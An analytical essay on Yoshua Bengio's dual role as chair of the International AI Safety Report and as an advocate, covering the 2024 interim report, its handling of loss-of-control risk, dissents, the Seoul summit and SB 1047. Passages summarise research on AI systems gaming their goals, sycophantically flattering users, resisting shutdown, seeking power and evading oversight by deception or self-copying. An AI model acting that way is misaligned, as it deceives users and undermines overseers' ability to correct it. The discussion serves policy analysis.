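The reports list contributors' employers. The interim report also mentions that one senior adviser had since moved to Meta, and it marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk. Bengio excluded private-sector input from that report to avoid conflicts of interest, although its list of contributors shows that Japan's nominee on the Panel worked for Sony. By 2026, the list also showed LawZero, the nonprofit AI laboratory Bengio had founded, next to his name.

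Employers are easier to list as interests than campaigning is. The interim report's passage on loss of control cites the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, which it says several hundred AI researchers signed. The passage does not mention that Bengio, the report's chair, was one of them. His signature was public, and the statement was relevant evidence of what researchers thought. But if a public commitment counts as an interest, this was a good place to disclose it in a footnote.

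Nothing in the 33 paragraphs restricts what the Chair may do outside the report. The ban on recommendations applies to reports, not to the people who produce them. Bengio could testify, support a bill or call for a treaty without getting permission, waiting until a draft was finished or explaining that he was speaking only for himself. His campaigning during these years broke none of the published rules, and any separation he kept between the two roles was voluntary.

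A ban on outside advocacy would have had drawbacks. The report depended on prominent researchers who were not paid civil servants, and many of them would not have stopped voicing their opinions about regulation in exchange for an advisory post. A ban would also have hidden Bengio's views without changing them. Milder rules were available, such as listing each contributor's policy positions beside their employer, or having the Chair pause his advocacy for a few weeks around each publication. These would have made it easier for ministers to tell when Bengio was speaking as Chair and when he was campaigning.

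### Other designs

In April 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a different division of power for a United Nations panel that governments were then negotiating. Politics and science would be in separate bodies. A committee of 15 to 20 experts without direct ties to industry or government would draft the annual report, and a council of 40 states would approve it but take no part in the writing. Robert Trager had been one of Bengio's co-authors on the 2023 paper about international institutions.

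The experts' text would stand unless two thirds of the council voted to amend it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote on its own, much as under Bengio's paragraph 33, but the nominee who objected to "likely" would need the support of 26 other members to change the word. Morse and colleagues preferred this to the IPCC's consensus rule because getting every government to agree would take too long for an annual report on a fast-moving subject.

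Two-thirds voting would stop a single government from blocking a sentence. But it would let 27 governments rewrite one against the experts' advice, and the proposal does not include the veto that scientists have at the IPCC. In that respect it protects the science less well than either the IPCC's rules or Bengio's. Its rules for the experts are more attractive. The experts would agree on the draft by consensus and include every credible position, so no individual would have the last word. This is close to the committee work that Pielke prefers, but nobody could break a deadlock a week before a summit. Governments did create a UN panel, but its founding document left the rules of procedure undefined, according to CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

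Bommasani would leave Bengio's report much as it is. He considers it the best summary of evidence available to policymakers, but he thinks bringing scientists to agreement is a separate job, which no existing body does for AI policy. He would give that job to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, starting with a standing working group, public debates and surveys of researchers before and after each meeting. He admits that the conference has its own problem of independence, since it relies heavily on money from AI companies. But its surveys could provide a count of how many researchers hold each view, which the sentence on loss of control lacked. The choice between "some" and "many" would then depend less on the chair's judgement.

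## The interim report of May 2024

Bengio first used his final say on the interim report, which the British government published on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The government also published the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. On subjects where Bengio had his own opinions, the report is mostly more cautious than what he published under his own name that spring and summer, with minor exceptions that tend toward urgency.

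### The 75 contributors

Bengio worked with 75 people. Governments and international bodies had nominated the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The rest were 26 senior advisers, 16 writers and a scientific lead. Bengio appointed the advisers and writers, so he chose most of the contributors.

The Panel commented on the scope at the start and on a full draft later. In between, the writers worked through the research with help from the senior advisers, topic specialists and a few outside organisations. Bengio's Secretariat thanked five British bodies for their support and feedback, including the AI Safety Institute, part of the government that had commissioned the report. Yi Zeng, China's nominee on the Panel, said in the British government's press release of 17 May that he was glad to see his "major suggestions" in the text, from the beginning to the final version.

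The reference list has more than 860 entries. Not all of them had passed peer review, so the report gives criteria for a high-quality source. Such a source should, for example, describe its methods, discuss objections in good faith and have "been influential in the scientific community". The last criterion favours well-known researchers, and Bengio was among the best known.

Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead, worked at Mila, Bengio's institute. He was also the last-named of 25 co-authors on *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a policy paper with Bengio as first author. Four of the senior advisers, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang, were also co-authors. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer, came from the KIRA Center, a German think tank on AI risks. These connections could be read as signs that Bengio had packed the group.

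But Bengio also appointed people who thought his fears exaggerated. The widest gap in views was between two senior advisers, Russell and Arvind Narayanan. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the book about losing control of superhuman AI that Bengio had read before he changed his mind. Russell also signed both the pause letter and the statement on extinction. Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, is known for exposing exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Soon after the extinction statement in 2023, he and two co-authors questioned in a published reply whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority.

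Russell and Narayanan were both still senior advisers on a later edition, so neither seems to have found the result intolerable.

The writers differed in similar ways. Mantas Mazeika had co-written an overview of catastrophic AI risks, which the report cites in its section on loss of control. Deborah Raji, of Mozilla, studied AI products that do not work as their sellers promise. The report reproduces a table from her research that classifies these failures, from impossible tasks to overstated capabilities. Yejin Choi had tested how badly language models handle common sense and multi-step problems.

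Neither of the researchers who shared the Turing Award with Bengio took part. Bengio's decision to exclude companies would have ruled out Meta's Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist to dismiss his worries. The interim report represents LeCun's view with a 2018 lecture in its discussion of future progress.

### Loss of control

The interim report defines loss of control as a possible future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even once they are clearly causing harm. It gives the subject about three of its 27 pages on risks, roughly as much space as it gives to jobs, and in those pages it calls the risk, its plausibility or its likelihood "highly contentious" three times.

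The interim report's argument starts with companies' plans to build agents, AI systems that pursue goals and act in the world with little supervision. Such a system might meet its developers' goal in a way they did not intend. Chatbots already do a mild version of this when they shift their stated opinions to match the user's, because users reward agreement. Some researchers have observed this sort of gaming more often in more capable systems, which can find more ways to do it. But developers have better tools for training and oversight than they used to, and some recent models are easier to control than older ones. The interim report concludes that it is unclear which trend will prevail.

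The report then discusses the mathematical models behind the fear that AI might resist its makers. These models describe idealised agents that plan well and pursue a fixed goal. Many of these agents would gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid being switched off, since these steps help with almost any goal. For example, an agent told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if somebody turns it off. But most of the models assume that the agent's goal is picked at random, whereas developers have a lot of influence over their systems' goals. The report also cites philosophical work that disputes whether a random goal would lead to all these behaviours. It concludes that the evidence supports the possibility of such behaviour under more realistic conditions only "weakly as of this writing".

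Bengio used the same research with fewer reservations in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024), a blog post of 9 July. Replying to people who expect advanced AI to be kind, he wrote that the clues from safety research "point in the opposite direction". He added that researchers had already detected evidence of inclinations toward self-preservation, deception and seeking power. "Detected" and "weakly supported" can both accurately describe a few early experiments, but they give readers different impressions. However, he also referred readers to the interim report for the "diversity of views about loss of control".

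Science published the final version of the policy paper on 20 May, three days after the interim report. In it, Bengio and colleagues warned that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems" if people are not careful enough, and described a possible large-scale loss of life and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". The interim report also discusses an irreversible loss of control, but states that it "is not necessarily catastrophic".

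"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" and the interim report use the same example. The paper says that computer worms have long been able to spread and avoid detection, as proof that controlling software is an old and unsolved problem. The interim report says that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly "without causing the internet to collapse". Bengio, Mindermann and Russell worked on both texts. They evidently knew that the example could be read either way, and in the report they allowed the more reassuring reading.

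Bengio was also more pessimistic than the report about solutions. Ten days before its publication, he told the University of Vienna's magazine, Rudolphina, that the problem of making AI safe by design was "maybe even unsolvable" (*How to avoid AI Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). The interim report agrees that no existing technique offers a quantitative guarantee of safety. It is more cautious about the longer term, saying that if the risk of losing control turns out to be large, fixing it could require fundamental progress, and that it is unclear whether this would take many years of preparation.

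The report's wording is more balanced than the evidence it cites. Its three pages on loss of control cite an early version of Bengio's policy paper three times, once as the source for the phrase "some leading researchers", which refers to Bengio and his co-authors. Elsewhere the report cites his written statement to a forum in the US Senate as evidence that some researchers now expect advanced agents sooner. For the opposite view, that researchers have made little progress toward the kind of AI others fear, it cites a 2021 paper by Melanie Mitchell and a 2018 paper by Gary Marcus. Both came out before ChatGPT, so the sceptical sources are older than the recent warnings they are meant to balance. By the spring of 2024 plenty of sceptics, including Narayanan, had written about the newer models, and the report could easily have cited one of them.

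### The pace of progress

Bengio's worry about losing control depended partly on how soon very capable AI might arrive. The interim report says experts disagree even about the near future, with some expecting slow progress and others rapid or extremely rapid progress. Its executive summary says some experts "think a slowdown of progress is by far most likely", while others consider extremely rapid progress possible or likely.

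The disagreement is mostly about scaling, which means training ever larger models on more data with more computing power. Developers had been using about four times as much computing power each year to train the leading models. The interim report projected that if recent trends continued, some models by the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much as the largest models published in 2023, and training methods would be 3 to 20 times as efficient. Together, these gains would be equivalent to using 120 to 2,000 times the computing power in about three years.

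Some researchers think that scaling, perhaps with a few moderate new ideas, could produce AI that performs at a broadly human level on most mental tasks. Sceptics reply that the current approach lacks basic parts of intelligence, such as understanding causes or learning a general idea from a few examples, and that more computing power will not supply them. If they are right, progress depends on rare and unpredictable breakthroughs, and human-level AI could be many years away. The interim report suggests that both camps could be partly right, since models reasoned worse than most people but were improving with each generation.

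The Science paper and the interim report both say, in almost the same sentence, that technology companies have enough cash to make their latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. The Science paper gives this as a reason to think there is "much room for further advances", and its next sentence is about improvements in hardware and algorithms. The interim report follows the sentence with a warning that growth beyond that point may be harder to finance, then discusses shortages of data, electricity and chips for more than a page.

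Bengio and colleagues admitted that they did not know how AI would develop. They wrote that "we must take seriously the possibility" of systems surpassing human abilities in many critical domains within the current decade or the next. In his July post, Bengio conceded more to the sceptics, allowing that progress could stall and human-level AI could take decades. When campaigning, he acknowledged this uncertainty but placed the burden of proof on those who dismissed the risk, saying people should have "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". The interim report does not assign the burden to either side.

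The same difference shows in how he handled disagreement about likelihoods. The executive summary lists large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control as risks that could emerge, "although the likelihood of these scenarios is debated among researchers". According to the report, people often disagree because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, whether those efforts will work and how fast AI will improve. Two scientists could therefore agree on every technical question and still disagree about the danger because one trusts governments more.

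In July Bengio also granted that experts may disagree about probabilities, but argued that extinction risks need special attention because the outcome would be so terrible, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". The Science paper is blunter, describing large-scale risks "that we are not on track to handle well". That is a judgement about how well governments and companies are doing, which the interim report mostly avoids making.

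It is hard to know whether Bengio or his colleagues softened the wording, though unpublished drafts might show who did. Either way, he had the final decision and approved sentences much weaker than his own on the subjects he cared about most. That counts against the idea that he used the report to spread his own level of alarm.

### Evidence and advice

Bengio sometimes clearly separated the report's conclusions from his own. On 28 June he gave an online talk to a conference of European AI researchers in Helsinki. Three of his slides in *Catastrophic AI risks and the governance of AGI projects* (Bengio, 2024) have a heading that begins "Report conclusion", with a "Personal conclusion" underneath. One heading gives the report's finding that tests of AI capabilities are useful but can miss dangers, and that no current method can guarantee safety. The personal conclusion below it is that governments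 and others should "invest massively" in AI that is safe by design.

The slides stated some of the report's conclusions more firmly than the report did. One reads "uncertain timeline, dangerous AI could be soon". The interim report also treats the timeline as uncertain, but it gives equal room to experts who expect a slowdown. Another reads "Competition between developers = race to the bottom for safety". The executive summary mentions incentives to release products quickly, "potentially at the cost of thorough risk management", which is a weaker claim than the equals sign makes. A slide has little room for qualifications, but both changes favour Bengio's campaign.

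In his blog post about the interim report, Bengio lists among its main takeaways that decisions by societies and policymakers will shape AI's future, which the report does say. He then adds that people should use this power "as soon as possible", given how uncertain the arrival of human-level AI is. A reader would take the urgency for one of the report's findings.

The report itself clearly gives advice in only one place, near the end. The introduction leaves policymakers to judge how much "prudence and caution" to show toward uncertain risks. But the concluding chapter invokes the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete. It says the principle creates "an urgent need to broker consensus" and calls for money and effort to study the risks and reduce them. Whether to adopt the principle is a choice about values, and governments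 disagree about it.

Six weeks later, in Helsinki, Bengio put the precautionary principle under "Personal conclusion". He was right to put it there, and the sentence in the report should have been treated the same way. In the press release, John McDermid, a senior adviser from the University of York, made the point neutrally by saying the report would be useful to "those wishing to apply the precautionary principle".

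This was a minor breach of the ban on policy recommendations. The sentence is a call for agreement and money, which few governments would object to, and does not mention licences, bans or a treaty. It is also missing from the executive summary, which ministers were far more likely to read. There is at least one other breach, a remark that "governance processes need to take into account" the inexpensive techniques that make finished models more capable. Nobody seems to have minded that remark because it is so technical.

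By contrast, the Science paper is full of proposals. Bengio and colleagues wanted developers of the most powerful AI to prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. They wanted strict rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches set milestones and relax if progress slows. They also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. In their summary they called this a "short consensus paper", although the consensus was among 25 people who had chosen to sign it. An official preparing for the Seoul summit could have received the paper and the interim report within a week of each other. Both were about the risks of advanced AI and listed Bengio first, but only the interim report had been through the Panel.

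In July, a TIME journalist asked Bengio about moving from pure science to policy advocacy. He did not object to the word "advocacy", and said he was still doing science but also spending a lot of time on regulation, the media and "talking to governments around the world" (*Yoshua Bengio*, Pillay, 2024). Some of those governments had nominees on his Panel.

### The Chair's note

Bengio could write whatever he liked in a two-page note near the end of the interim report. He wrote about how the group had worked and what it should do better. The note does not mention extinction, loss of control or regulation, although he considered loss of control more serious than some of his colleagues did.

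Bengio wrote that discussing capabilities and risks "in a balanced way has been especially important to me". He was satisfied with how the group had weighed the evidence in the time it had, but expected the next report to cover more research, be more explicit about how convincing individual studies were, and give shorter and more nuanced assessments. With only six months, the group had had to make difficult choices about scope and had given some important issues little or no attention. He wanted to expand the coverage of two in particular, the "AI Divide" (the gap between the few countries that build advanced AI and everyone else) and AI's effect on the environment.

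Bengio also said that the group had deliberately excluded companies and had heard from only a "very limited set" of civil society organisations. He invited both to send evidence for the full report. He was confident that restricting the interim report to general-purpose AI had been right, though he admitted that the category is hard to define precisely.

Bengio's restraint in the note is some of the best evidence that he took the separation seriously. The note was signed and kept separate from the report's findings, so he could have stated his views there without being accused of sneaking them in. But a reader who knew nothing about him would have finished the report without learning that its chair had a strong opinion on its most disputed question.

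### Ireland's objections

The page after the Chair's note, headed "Differing views", has two entries, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland. None of the other 31 Panel members recorded a differing view there.

Seoighe's first complaint was that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report describes the future of AI as undecided, but he thought its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take it less seriously. He was concerned about the cumulative effect of many findings rather than the accuracy of any one, so small wording changes would be less likely to resolve his complaint.

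Seoighe had a point about the report's gloom. The introduction and conclusion mention AI's promise for medicine, education and research, but the chapters in between are about risks and the weaknesses of the methods for reducing them. The writers warn that they have not tried to assess the benefits fully. Seoighe's diagnosis is less convincing for the sections on extreme risks, where the writers repeatedly stress how little evidence there is. The gloom comes more from the report's overall plan than from its treatment of extreme risks, Bengio's favourite subject.

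In his second entry, Seoighe asked for future editions to examine how generative AI affects education, democracy and the spread of information, and to cover the range of regulations that might reduce such harms, along with technical solutions. He also wanted assessments of AI's effect on human rights before developers build and release a system, and called their absence "a significant omission".

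Given the request about regulation, it was odd that the writers left out policy interventions altogether and covered only technical methods. The rules stopped them from recommending policies but not from describing them, and a fair survey of what different countries had tried would have been honest brokering in Pielke's sense. The omission protected Bengio from any suspicion that he was promoting licences, but it made the report less useful to the ministers who would have to choose between policies.

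Nobody answered Seoighe in print. Bengio promises improvements in his note, but they don't include human rights assessments or changes to the report's tone. He may have replied privately, but readers of the published report have to judge the objection for themselves.

Other Panel members may have had complaints that they raised more gently. Bronwyn Fox, Australia's nominee, called the report "brave and insightful" in the press release, then said she looked forward to her country "elevating the voices and experience of First Nations peoples" in later reports. Ziv Katzir, Israel's nominee, thought it perhaps the most balanced attempt yet to map what will shape AI's development. The British government chose which statements to publish, so the praise is weak evidence of how satisfied the whole Panel was.

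### Criticism of the scope

Murad Hemmadi, a Canadian reporter outside the Panel, noticed the same emphasis as Seoighe. In *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*, Hemmadi (2024) wrote that the group had deliberately focused on AI's possible liabilities and called the concerns it listed "well-worn". They were, but governments had told Bengio to summarise existing research, so a report full of new ones would have been a bad sign.

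The restriction to general-purpose AI drew a more serious objection, because much of the best-documented harm comes from simpler systems. The report conceded that such systems can pose significant risks, for instance in hiring, and said it concentrated on general-purpose AI because of the short deadline. But its section on bias included evidence that didn't involve systems like ChatGPT. It used research on facial recognition, algorithms that underestimated how ill Black patients were, and a US lawsuit over age discrimination in recruitment. If Bengio had wanted to keep attention on catastrophe, he could have enforced the restriction strictly, which would have made that section much thinner.

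Some campaigners on discrimination and privacy had asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophic risks because, as he recalled in the July post, they thought it would "suck all the air out of the room". Marietje Schaake, a Stanford policy expert and one of his senior advisers, put present harms such as bias and disinformation ahead of future ones in her statement about the report, though she wanted governments to deal with both.

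Bengio replied that nobody asks people to stop discussing climate change because child labour also matters. When Pillay suggested that governments have limited attention, he argued that the opposite of crowding out was happening, and pointed to the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI, which both covered immediate and extreme risks. He also thought that people worried about extinction had good reason to defend democracy and human rights, since a dictator surrounded by yes-men would handle a dangerous technology badly. His examples show that policymakers can address both kinds of risk in one document, but not how officials divide their time and money afterwards, which was the campaigners' concern.

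The campaigners had less to complain about in the interim report than in its chair. In its executive summary, the report described scams, fake sexual images and biased decisions as relatively well documented. It found no strong evidence that current AI could help people make biological weapons, no substantial evidence yet that AI could automate sophisticated hacking, and broad agreement that it was not capable enough to escape human control. An official who wanted to act only on proven harms would have found more support in the report for a law against deepfakes than for the licences Bengio was asking for.

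## The reception in Seoul, May 2024

Governments first responded together to the interim report at the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain co-hosted on 21 and 22 May. President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders on the first day. Ministers were due to meet in person for just over three hours on the second, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*. Under the UK government's programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), participants in one of the two ministerial sessions were to "draw on" the interim report when they discussed emerging risks and ways to reduce them. The session also included presentations on the new national AI safety institutes.

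Michelle Donelan had predicted that Bengio's work would play "a substantial role" in the talks. Nobody seems to have published a record of what ministers said about it there, so the main evidence is what governments signed. A government welcomes a report by thanking the people who wrote it, accepts it by adopting its estimates, and acts on it by doing something it would not otherwise have done. It can take any of these steps without taking the next.

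### What governments signed

The leaders of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, together with the European Union. They did not mention the interim report in the declaration, although they referred to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the OECD's AI principles and a UN resolution. They also looked forward to the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

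The same leaders did mention Bengio's report in an annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. They said they intended to use scientific assessments, such as Bengio's, to "guide and align" their policies "where appropriate". This was the strongest commitment about the report that any government signed in Seoul, but it let each government use other assessments as well and decide when using them was appropriate.

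On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which they "note the publication" of the interim report. Diplomats use "note" to acknowledge a document without approving it, but the leaders had used "welcome" for the OECD principles. The ministers were warmer about future editions, looking forward to the final version and resolving "to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". Governments had commissioned only one report at Bletchley, so the plural "reports" was encouraging for anyone who wanted the assessment to continue.

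British officials slightly overstated what ministers had agreed in Seoul. They told journalists in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that states had "resolved to support future reports". A minister gave Parliament a similar account, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Seoul Summit*. "Support" could mean money or staff, which the ministers in Seoul had not promised.

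### Who did not sign

Of the 30 countries with a nominee on Bengio's Expert Advisory Panel, only Brazil, China and Ireland did not sign the Ministerial Statement. Brazil and Ireland are also missing from the government's list of participants, also titled *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), so they may not have attended. But eight other countries, including Kenya, Mexico and the Netherlands, signed without appearing on that list. Ireland's nominee had recorded the only two differing views in the interim report, but nothing suggests that his objections were connected to Ireland's missing signature.

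*Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI* (Landi, 2024) reported that China joined the talks but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, the hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, so it had no part in the two texts that leaders signed the day before. British officials did not explain why China had not signed the statement, but they stressed that Chinese representatives had taken part in the discussions on safety.

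China's decision does not show that it objected to Bengio's work. The Ministerial Statement mentioned the report in only one paragraph, and it also covered biological weapons, human rights law, copyright and many other subjects to which a government might object. A few days earlier, in the British government's press release of 17 May, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University had called the report "timely and authoritative", and China's own nominee had also praised it. However, Yao was one of Bengio's senior advisers, and neither man was speaking for the Chinese government.

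### The Korean host's reading

In a foreword he wrote before the summit, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, called the report "vital groundwork for global collaboration". He mentioned risks ranging from biased systems to AI beyond human control. He hoped experts would later find ways to reduce risk that were "acceptable and tailored to the specific context of both developed and developing countries". He also wanted a future in which innovation and responsible AI could coexist.

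Lee's concern for developing countries matched the plan in Bengio's Chair's note to expand coverage of the AI divide. The two had less in common on innovation, because the interim report deliberately did not assess AI's benefits in full. Whether a safety measure is "acceptable" is also a political decision for governments, although scientists can judge whether it works.

The foreword is headed "A critical step forward and a Call to Action on AI Safety", although the report was not allowed to recommend any action. But on the eve of the summit, Song Sang-hoon, an official in Lee's ministry, said that Korea would present safety, innovation and inclusion as the three goals of AI governance, "expanding beyond AI safety alone". The ministers then organised their statement under those three headings. In the closing remarks quoted by the UK government, Lee talked about safety institutes and low-power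 chips but did not mention the report.

Japan's delegation seems to have had other priorities too. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), a summary by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes how Nishida used the session on safety to introduce his country's new AI Safety Institute and its work with the G7, but does not mention the interim report. Ministries tend to write up what their own people said, so this is only weak evidence of how much attention the report received.

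### Welcome, acceptance and action

There is good evidence that the report was well received. Two ministers wrote forewords, several Panel members publicly praised the report, and 27 governments said they looked forward to the next version.

It is much harder to show that governments accepted the findings. Ministers agreed that AI could pose severe risks if it helped people outside governments obtain chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They also wanted more data on highly capable agents. This is compatible with the interim report, which treats both dangers as possible but finds little sign of them in current systems. But the ministers did not attribute any of it to Bengio and his colleagues, and did not mention that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

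Governments had also held most of these views before the report existed. In the Bletchley Declaration, they had expressed concern about deliberate misuse, problems of control, and cybersecurity and biotechnology in particular. In the Statement of Intent, they newly accepted that a scientific assessment should inform their policies, which is different from accepting this report's findings.

Governments and companies announced many measures in Seoul, but little of this can be traced to the report. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring and managing the risks of their most advanced models. Ten countries and the EU backed an international network of safety institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces these institutes to a British taskforce from April 2023. Britain, the United States and Japan had announced or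 established theirs by February 2024, three months before the interim report came out.

Ministers also agreed to develop proposals for risk thresholds, the points at which an AI system's abilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. They wanted the proposals ready for discussion before the next summit, in France. Bengio and his writers had not recommended thresholds, and their rules would not have allowed them to. The only decision that clearly followed from the report was to continue the work.

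That is a modest result, but it would have been surprising if governments had done more. They had received the report less than a week earlier, and officials normally settle most of a summit's wording in advance.

### A policy paper in the same week

Science published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" on 20 May, the day before the leaders met. It was the first clear case of Bengio publishing his own proposals alongside the official assessment, on the same subject and for much the same audience.

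Bengio and his colleagues had released an earlier version of the paper, with a policy supplement, in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit and his appointment as chair. Common Dreams' *Tech Experts Warn Humanity Must Act Now* quoted a computer scientist's warning that advanced AI systems "are not toys". Stuart Russell used the same words in his statement for the final version, seven months later. By then Bengio and his colleagues had updated the paper to take account of Bletchley. They credited governments with some "positive steps" but concluded that their plans "fall critically short in view of the rapid progress in AI capabilities".

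The paper called for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called for governments to set up expert regulators that could act quickly and to give them far more money than they were due to receive. The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion.

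Bengio and his co-authors wanted governments to protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, register the most powerful models and monitor the use of supercomputers, so that regulators would know what companies were building. Outside auditors would have access from the start of a model's development, and could examine its inner workings and train it further to find out what it might be capable of. Existing policies often asked companies only to report the results of voluntary tests shortly before release.

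Developers of the most powerful systems would meet their burden of proof with a "safety case", a structured argument that identifies what could go wrong, describes the company's precautions and gives evidence that the system will stay within agreed limits. Regulators would set the limits, check the argument and hold the company liable if its claims were false. The authors thought this could work even among people who disagree about AI's future, because a weak system is easier to prove safe than a powerful one.

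The authors wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of future systems that might escape human control, restrict what those systems could do in important social roles, and require security strong enough to keep out hackers working for other states. They would have spared small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from most of the bureaucracy.

The interim report covers some of the same safety methods, including safety cases, but only assesses how well they work. Bengio and his co-authors also said which ones governments should make compulsory.

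Six people worked on both texts: Bengio, Sören Mindermann, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Song called the report an "important foundation" in a quotation she gave the British government on 17 May. In Oxford's press release three days later, she called explosive progress in AI "the biggest opportunity and at the same time the biggest risk for mankind".

The paper's acknowledgements disclosed that one author, David Krueger, had worked for the British government's AI taskforce in 2023. They did not mention that Bengio was chairing an assessment for the same government or that Mindermann was its scientific lead, though those roles were at least as relevant.

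### The paper and the summit's results

The Seoul agreements look more like the paper than the report. Bengio and his co-authors had asked companies to make "if-then" commitments, stating what precautions they would take if a model had particular dangerous abilities. Sixteen companies promised something similar the day after the paper was published. Bengio and his co-authors had also proposed rules that take effect when AI reaches certain milestones, and two days after publication ministers agreed to work on thresholds.

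The final version came out too late to have prompted either decision. The 2023 version could have contributed, but so could many other publications. The paper cited earlier research on dangerous capabilities, some of it by Bengio. The companies' promises were also voluntary, and the paper treated such promises as a stopgap until governments could pass binding rules. Russell said in the press release that the paper "calls for strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

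In undated slides about the interim report, Bengio listed an "international agreement on risk thresholds" under the heading "Personal conclusion", not as one of the report's conclusions.

### Whether readers kept the two apart

In the governments' signed statements, the ministers named the interim report and called it independent, and neither they nor the leaders mentioned the paper. There is no sign that any delegation confused the two publications, though the statements show little about what delegates had read before the meeting.

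Others hoped the paper would play a part in the talks. The Canadian Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024) quoted the institute's research director, Daniel Roy, who expected the paper to provide "a firm foundation for productive conversations" in Seoul. The institute's president, Tony Gaffney, said the recommendations would be "on the table in South Korea" when he attended a forum there. The British government had used very similar language about the interim report.

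Reporters mostly told the documents apart but missed the connection between them. LBC's *World leaders need to 'get serious' about AI* (2024), a Press Association story from the first morning of the summit, begins with the paper and gives it more than twice as much space as the report. It accurately describes the paper as a call for stronger action and the report as a survey of what experts are unsure about. But it does not name Bengio, who led both, so a reader would have come away thinking that two separate groups of scientists had spoken up in the same week, one alarmed and the other uncertain.

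Some accounts also obscured how much influence Bengio had over the report. He had appointed the writers and approved the text, while the experts nominated by governments had only advised. The Independent's *AI experts 'uncertain' on technology's future, report says* attributed the report to those experts, and CSIS attributed it to an advisory panel. In Canada, by contrast, Hemmadi had called it "Bengio's landmark report" in a headline. In September, Pillay introduced Bengio to TIME's readers with a list of extreme risks "according to his research", linking to the paper in Science, and described the interim report two sentences later. Pillay did not mention that the paper was a set of policy proposals.

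Bengio may have added to the confusion. According to The Millennium Project's *AI summit in Korea* (2024), he discussed the Science paper in one of the online sessions held alongside the summit. He had every right to, and the host, David Wood of the project's British branch, had presumably asked him about it. But anyone following both events would have seen the chair of the official assessment promoting his own recommendations while ministers had the assessment in front of them.

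In Kingdon's terms, the two publications supplied a problem and a set of solutions just as governments were paying attention. A policy entrepreneur tries to arrange this combination, and Oxford's press office openly linked the paper to the summit. However, governments had chosen the date of the report, the paper's main proposals predated Bengio's appointment, and it is unclear whether he had any say in when Science published it. He could at least have stated in the acknowledgements that he chaired the International AI Safety Report and that the paper's recommendations were not part of it.

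## Campaigning for California's SB 1047 in 2024

On 7 August 2024, less than three months after the interim report came out, Bengio asked California's leaders to pass Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have made developers of the most powerful AI models test them for catastrophic dangers before release. In May he had told governments in general what to do, but now he was taking sides in a vote on a specific bill. He was still chairing the full report, which was due early the next year and could not recommend this law or any other.

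### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. Three campaign groups sponsored it, including the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a copy of the final text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

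The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, and models made by training one of these further with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. No model at the time had used enough computing power to qualify. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, put the most advanced ones at roughly a tenth of the necessary amount. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the number of operations, but it could not have lowered the $100 million threshold.

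The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from acts by a model with little human supervision that would be crimes if a person committed them. Other harms of similar severity counted too, but the definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

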